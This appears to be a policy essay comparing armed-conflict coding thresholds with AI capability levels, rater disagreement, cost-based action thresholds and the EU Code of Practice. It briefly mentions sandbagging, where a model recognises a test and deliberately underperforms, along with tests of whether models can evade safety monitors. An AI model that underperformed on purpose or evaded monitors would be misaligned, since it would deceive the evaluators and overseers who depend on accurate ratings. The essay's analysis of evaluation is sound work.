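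These objections rule out a limit based on perplexity alone. But Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as resting on loss "and other measurements", so their positions are closer than they seem. Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies to check the figures. His measures track the danger more directly, but they require some of the judgement that a single number was supposed to remove. Anthropic and METR have found the speed-up of research very hard to measure.

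OpenAI has not settled on a single number for legislation either. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) says the company is asking for mandatory national rules that are "capability-based", but also supports SB 53, which relies on compute.

### Operations, predictions and deaths

Compute and perplexity thresholds have some of the appeal of UCDP's 25-death threshold. "More than 10²⁵ operations" and "25 deaths in a year" are both easy to understand, and an outsider could in principle check the first against computer logs and the second against death records. In practice, this evidence can be unavailable, because reporters cannot get to some wars and AI developers usually keep their compute secret from competitors.

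All three numbers are also proxies. UCDP uses deaths to identify organised armed conflict, and lawmakers use compute to identify models that might be dangerous. In both cases an accurate count can still produce a misleading label, which is why the Heidelberg researchers object to relying on deaths alone.

A compute threshold differs from a death-count threshold because a death is itself a harm, so UCDP records something that matters even when it misjudges the kind of conflict. Compute matters only as an indicator of capability, and 10²⁶ operations could go into a model that only forecasts the weather. When the link between compute and capability weakens, the threshold no longer serves its purpose. Reporting has changed since 1975, but 25 deaths are as grave now as they were then, while 10²⁵ operations produce a far more capable model than they did three years ago.

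Much of the uncertainty in UCDP's data is about the number of deaths. A developer can know its own compute to within a few per cent, and most of the uncertainty is about what that compute can do. Better record-keeping would therefore improve UCDP's count a great deal but do little to improve a compute threshold. Developers also choose how much compute to use, and they know the threshold before they start. A government that wants to stay off UCDP's list has to prevent deaths or hide them, whereas a developer can stay below 10²⁶ by training more efficiently, report its total honestly, and still release a model as dangerous as one above the threshold.

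## What carries over from conflict scales to AI levels

Conflict coders and AI evaluators both use uneven evidence to assign one of a few ordered labels, and both have the most trouble with cases near the boundary between two labels. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same result. Conflict researchers call this inter-coder agreement, and their experience suggests that careful wording alone will not produce it.

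Small studies of AI ratings have had the same difficulty. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18, and 11 of their 12 disagreements were one level apart. The researchers concluded that such small differences were unlikely to dominate the overall results. That is reasonable when many scores are combined into one assessment, but not when a single level triggers safeguards.

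In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a human reviewer checked an AI judge's ratings on a five-point severity scale. The two agreed on 98% of the cases at level 1 and 97% at level 5. The reviewer rejected 15 of the 19 ratings at level 4, but kappa was still 0.80.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A UCDP coder tries to establish how many people died, which is a fact even if nobody ever learns it. Someone who rates an AI model is forecasting what people could do with it, which depends on their skill, on tools that nobody has built yet and on the defences they will meet. If a company restricts a model and no attack follows, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the rating was a false alarm. The World Bank's unpublished forecasts of conflict are therefore a closer parallel to AI ratings than UCDP's yearly labels are.

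Most conflict datasets also come from outsiders, while AI developers assess themselves, as governments do when they decide whether their own fighting is an armed conflict. Governments have not done this reliably. In 2025 the US government said it was in an armed conflict when it wanted to use force, but said there were no "hostilities" when it wanted to avoid a deadline. GovAI points out that Anthropic still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

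HIIK can correct a conflict's level in the following year's file, and little harm follows. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose parameters people have already downloaded, and it cannot undo an attack in either case. A developer that is equally unsure whether two models have a given ability should therefore be more cautious with the downloadable one. A capability level does not reflect this difference, because it is the same for both models.

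AI evaluators can repeat a test, whereas conflict researchers can't rerun a war. In *AgentStripes* (2026), panels of AI judges rated AI agents on a list of capabilities, using a file of evidence about each agent. When a second panel rated the same files for eight agents, 13% of the ratings changed. In 22 comparisons where both the panel and the file differed, 25% changed. The groups were small, but the gap suggests that differences in the evidence gathered caused a good part of the disagreement. Conflict researchers can seldom separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the coders.

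Rerunning a test does not correct for what researchers call sandbagging, in which a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. A hundred runs could all give the same level, and that level would be too low. Governments also hide deaths, but conflict coders can check with hospitals, local newspapers and the other side. People evaluating an AI model often have little evidence except what the model does in the test.

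### When to act on an uncertain rating

Since a release may be hard to undo, a miss can cost far more than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Applying them is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

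*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn 2009) gives the same rule for medicine, where a false alarm is treating a healthy patient and a miss is failing to treat a sick one.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Apply the safeguards above |
|---|---|
| **The same** | 50% |
| **4 times** | 20% |
| **19 times** | 5% |
| **99 times** | 1% |

Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and four raters say a model has crossed the threshold if they think it more likely than not that it has.

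| | Probability of having crossed | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A** | 2% | Below | No new safeguards |
| **Rater B** | 10% | Below | Apply safeguards |
| **Rater C** | 40% | Below | Apply safeguards |
| **Rater D** | 70% | Above | Apply safeguards |

A kappa calculated from the levels would count the disagreement between B and D, which is harmless because they agree on what to do. It would not count the important disagreement, between A and B, who agree about the level but not about what to do. A staff survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50%" has the same defect, because it puts A, B and C together.

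Raters who agree on the probability can also want different actions because they disagree about how bad each error would be. If a false alarm meant halting development and was ten times as bad, while a miss was no worse than before, the probability needed to act would rise from 5% to 34%, and B would no longer act. This may help explain why OpenAI readily treated doubtful models as High but only partly paused work when it could not rule out Critical. But a miss at Critical should also be worse, and if both errors become ten times as bad, the probability needed to act stays at 5%.

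A developer also should not decide alone how much each error in the rule counts, because it bears the burden of a false alarm itself, while the public would bear most of the harm from a miss. If the company counts only a fifth of that harm, it will wait until the probability reaches 21% rather than 5%. However, *M* should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half of the harm from a miss, the threshold rises from 5% to about 10%.

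Another option is often to test further. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when that makes sense, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the higher one, and tests in between.

Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that, as before, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 19. If running the test adds a loss of 0.1, including the delay, it is worth running when *p* is between 1.3% and 17%. If it adds 0.5, that range shrinks to between 3.9% and 8.5%. A laboratory trial so slow that newer models come out before it finishes adds a very large loss, which favours turning on the safeguards first.

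Nobody knows *p*, *F* or *M* precisely, so the formula can make guesses look like a calculation. But a company that does nothing until danger is more likely than not is also guessing. It assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which few people would defend for biological weapons if they saw it written down.

### Thresholds on risk instead of capability

Developers must estimate harm to judge how serious a miss would be, so they could set their thresholds on harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines this option. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable,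 and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries with two such limits have a separate rule for boundary cases between them, which requires operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Risk thresholds would give AI levels the common unit they lack. A developer's top level in cybersecurity might allow a hundred times as much expected harm as its top level in biology, and nobody could tell from the names. If both were stated in expected deaths or economic damage, the company could see where it was spending too little on safety. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to call an estimate acceptable after seeing it.

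Risk from AI is much harder to estimate than capability. AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, whereas aviation has a long record of flights and failures. A fixed limit on risk also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a possible attack to a different assessor, so that no one person can steer the result. This helps against bias but can magnify error. If an attack needs five steps and each assessor puts the chance of success at 20%, the chance that all five succeed is about 0.03%. If each assessor says 40%, the chance is about 1%, which is 32 times as high.

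They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. That seems right for now. Evaluators can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about harm, and Google DeepMind's definition of its biological threshold leaves room for this. But developers have hardly begun the work on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. It credits the company's definition of severe harm but recommends setting a maximum acceptable risk in each area, ideally with a probability and a severity.

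### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has a procedure for this, though developers set most of the numbers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company that signs the voluntary code should meet its safety duties under the AI Act. For each serious risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the company defines tiers based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached.

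The company must also leave a safety margin. This works like the gap below Google DeepMind's critical levels but must also allow for safeguards failing. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must act (for example, by restricting, withholding or recalling the model), add safeguards, and assess the model again before going ahead.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but have to do so in advance. That should stop a company from loosening its standard just before a release, but it doesn't make one company's tiers match another's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds biological evaluations hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Developers in Europe are therefore much like HIIK and UCDP, which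 each follow their own rules and have no shared codebook.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searches early and still finds nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty. The second applies if the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", judged partly by whether it scores no higher than the reference model on light tests. This exception saves work, but it can pass a mistake from one model to the next. A reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared need not have gone through the Code's full assessment, but the company must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

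Deciding who counts as independent is also becoming a rating problem. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and some had concerns. The Code also protects outside researchers who test a model after release. A company normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days, a much weaker power than the veto Anthropic had over METR's review.

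Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

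The Code requires a company's report to the AI Office to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for many more. The Office could give the same samples to two evaluators who work separately and compare their ratings. Repeating this for several companies would show whether their evaluators disagree because the models differ or because the evaluators grade differently.

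### Showing the disagreement

Publishing each rater's answer would be an easy improvement, because an average can hide disagreements that raters have reasons for. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and on some factors, when one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. More practice with the rating form would not have reconciled them, because they held different views of what an AI should do in such conversations. An average of their scores might have described a position that none of them held.

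Developers could publish a rating of 40% without helping anyone build a weapon, even though the details of weapons tests have to stay secret. The reasons behind the rating might help someone build one, so developers may have to withhold them, and outsiders would then be able to measure a disagreement without always being able to resolve it. As a partial answer, the reviewers in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* try to mark where non-public evidence shaped their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Individual raters could add a similar line to their answers. They should also be able to leave out their names, since staff may rate less honestly if a colleague or a plaintiff's lawyer can identify them.

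Publishing separate judgements already has a precedent. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low, and Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

If developers published a list of unclear cases, as UCDP does, readers could see whether a high rating reflects danger or doubt. Anthropic's old policy had something similar. As GovAI notes, it placed cyber operations under "active assessment", but that entry covered a whole field instead of a particular model. Companies could use such a list to put off awkward decisions. To prevent this, a developer should apply the higher level's safeguards to every model on the list, name the missing evidence and set a date for a decision. OpenAI was still calling its High rating in biology a precaution after 14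 months, which suggests that the date matters.

Publishing a range beside the best estimate is harder to defend, because the range may imply precision that the evidence doesn't support. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely better than chance. A range based on such ratings would reflect the raters more than the harms. But the word "low" can hide just as much uncertainty. If the threshold for action is 5%, a range of 1% to 30% at least shows that the evidence has not settled whether to act. The Code allows companies to express risk as a probability distribution, but it also accepts a single word such as "moderate", which is of little use for the cost rule.

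Ranges would deserve more trust if someone later checked them against what happened. The Code already asks developers to estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier, and those estimates could be checked this way. When a company's forecasts are well calibrated, about two in ten events given a 20% chance should happen. An outsider would have to judge which events had happened, since the company could otherwise grade its own forecasts.

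### Fixing the rules in advance

A fixed rule for combining evidence can remove one source of disagreement almost completely. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed security weaknesses in a system that lets AI agents make payments. They only entered values for separate factors, and a formula turned those values into a score and a severity band. The bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, and any remaining disagreement came from the values entered. This agreement doesn't show that the bands were right. A consistent formula can still produce odd results, as it does in HIIK's tables.

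AI tests also go out of date much faster than HIIK's indicators. A rigid rule would have kept counting Astra's perfect score on the cybersecurity test that OpenAI had to replace. Developers should therefore publish a default rule and explain any departure from it in writing. They could raise a level on their own judgement, but should need an outside reviewer's agreement to lower one.

The rule also has to cover ties, and telling raters to be "conservative" is not enough. The assessors of security controls gave ambiguous cases the lower score, which is cautious because their scale measures protection, but on a scale of danger the cautious choice would be the higher score. For *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), three coders recorded whether insurance covers various AI risks. If discussion did not settle a case, they moved it towards the weaker claim, whether the stronger claim was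 that a policy covered the risk or excluded it. That works for describing the insurance market but would be a poor way to decide when a safeguard is needed.

Choices like these can be mistaken for technical details. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives the example of OpenAI counting Astra's refusals as correct answers. She considers this defensible, but it is a decision about which error to prefer, and OpenAI does not distinguish it from a technical decision in the system card. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgements developers have to make, and that each company record its decisions there. Companies could still make different choices, but readers would know where to find them.

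When a rule changes, recoding old cases keeps a series comparable. Developers can do this more easily than conflict researchers because they can run a stored model again under the new definition. The Code requires a log of how and why a company changed its framework, but the log does not show what level last year's model would have now. Retesting every retired model after each revision would be expensive, but retesting a few would be enough. The people grading the answers need not know which model produced them, since knowing that an old model had caused no catastrophe could influence their ratings. The retested models should include any that the company uses as a safe reference, because a mistake in that model's rating can affect later models.

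### Separating the rating from its consequence

If a high rating automatically brings heavy burdens, the people who assign ratings have a reason to choose one just below it. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's arguments for abandoning its old system. The remedy is to have one group estimate the probability that a model has crossed a threshold and another decide how harmful each error would be. The second group should publish its answer before the tests begin. The EU's Code partly does this by dividing responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

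There is a good argument for tying a rating closely to its consequence. Anthropic wanted its levels to make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it says they did lead to stronger safeguards. A rating that commits nobody to anything would lose that effect. But different people can rate the model and act on the rating without breaking that tie. If the published threshold is 5% and the raters estimate 10%, the developer should apply the safeguards without further debate.

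Separating the rating from the choice of threshold also keeps people from counting the same caution twice. Suppose raters think there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous but report 8% to be safe. A body that acts at 5% will apply safeguards that it would not have applied at 2%. After enough of these false alarms, people inside the company may stop taking the ratings seriously. Raters should give their honest estimate and leave the caution to whoever sets the threshold.

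Separating two groups of employees at one company removes the pressure on a rater to avoid a particular result, but both groups still stand to gain from a successful release of the model. At least some of the raters should therefore work outside the company.
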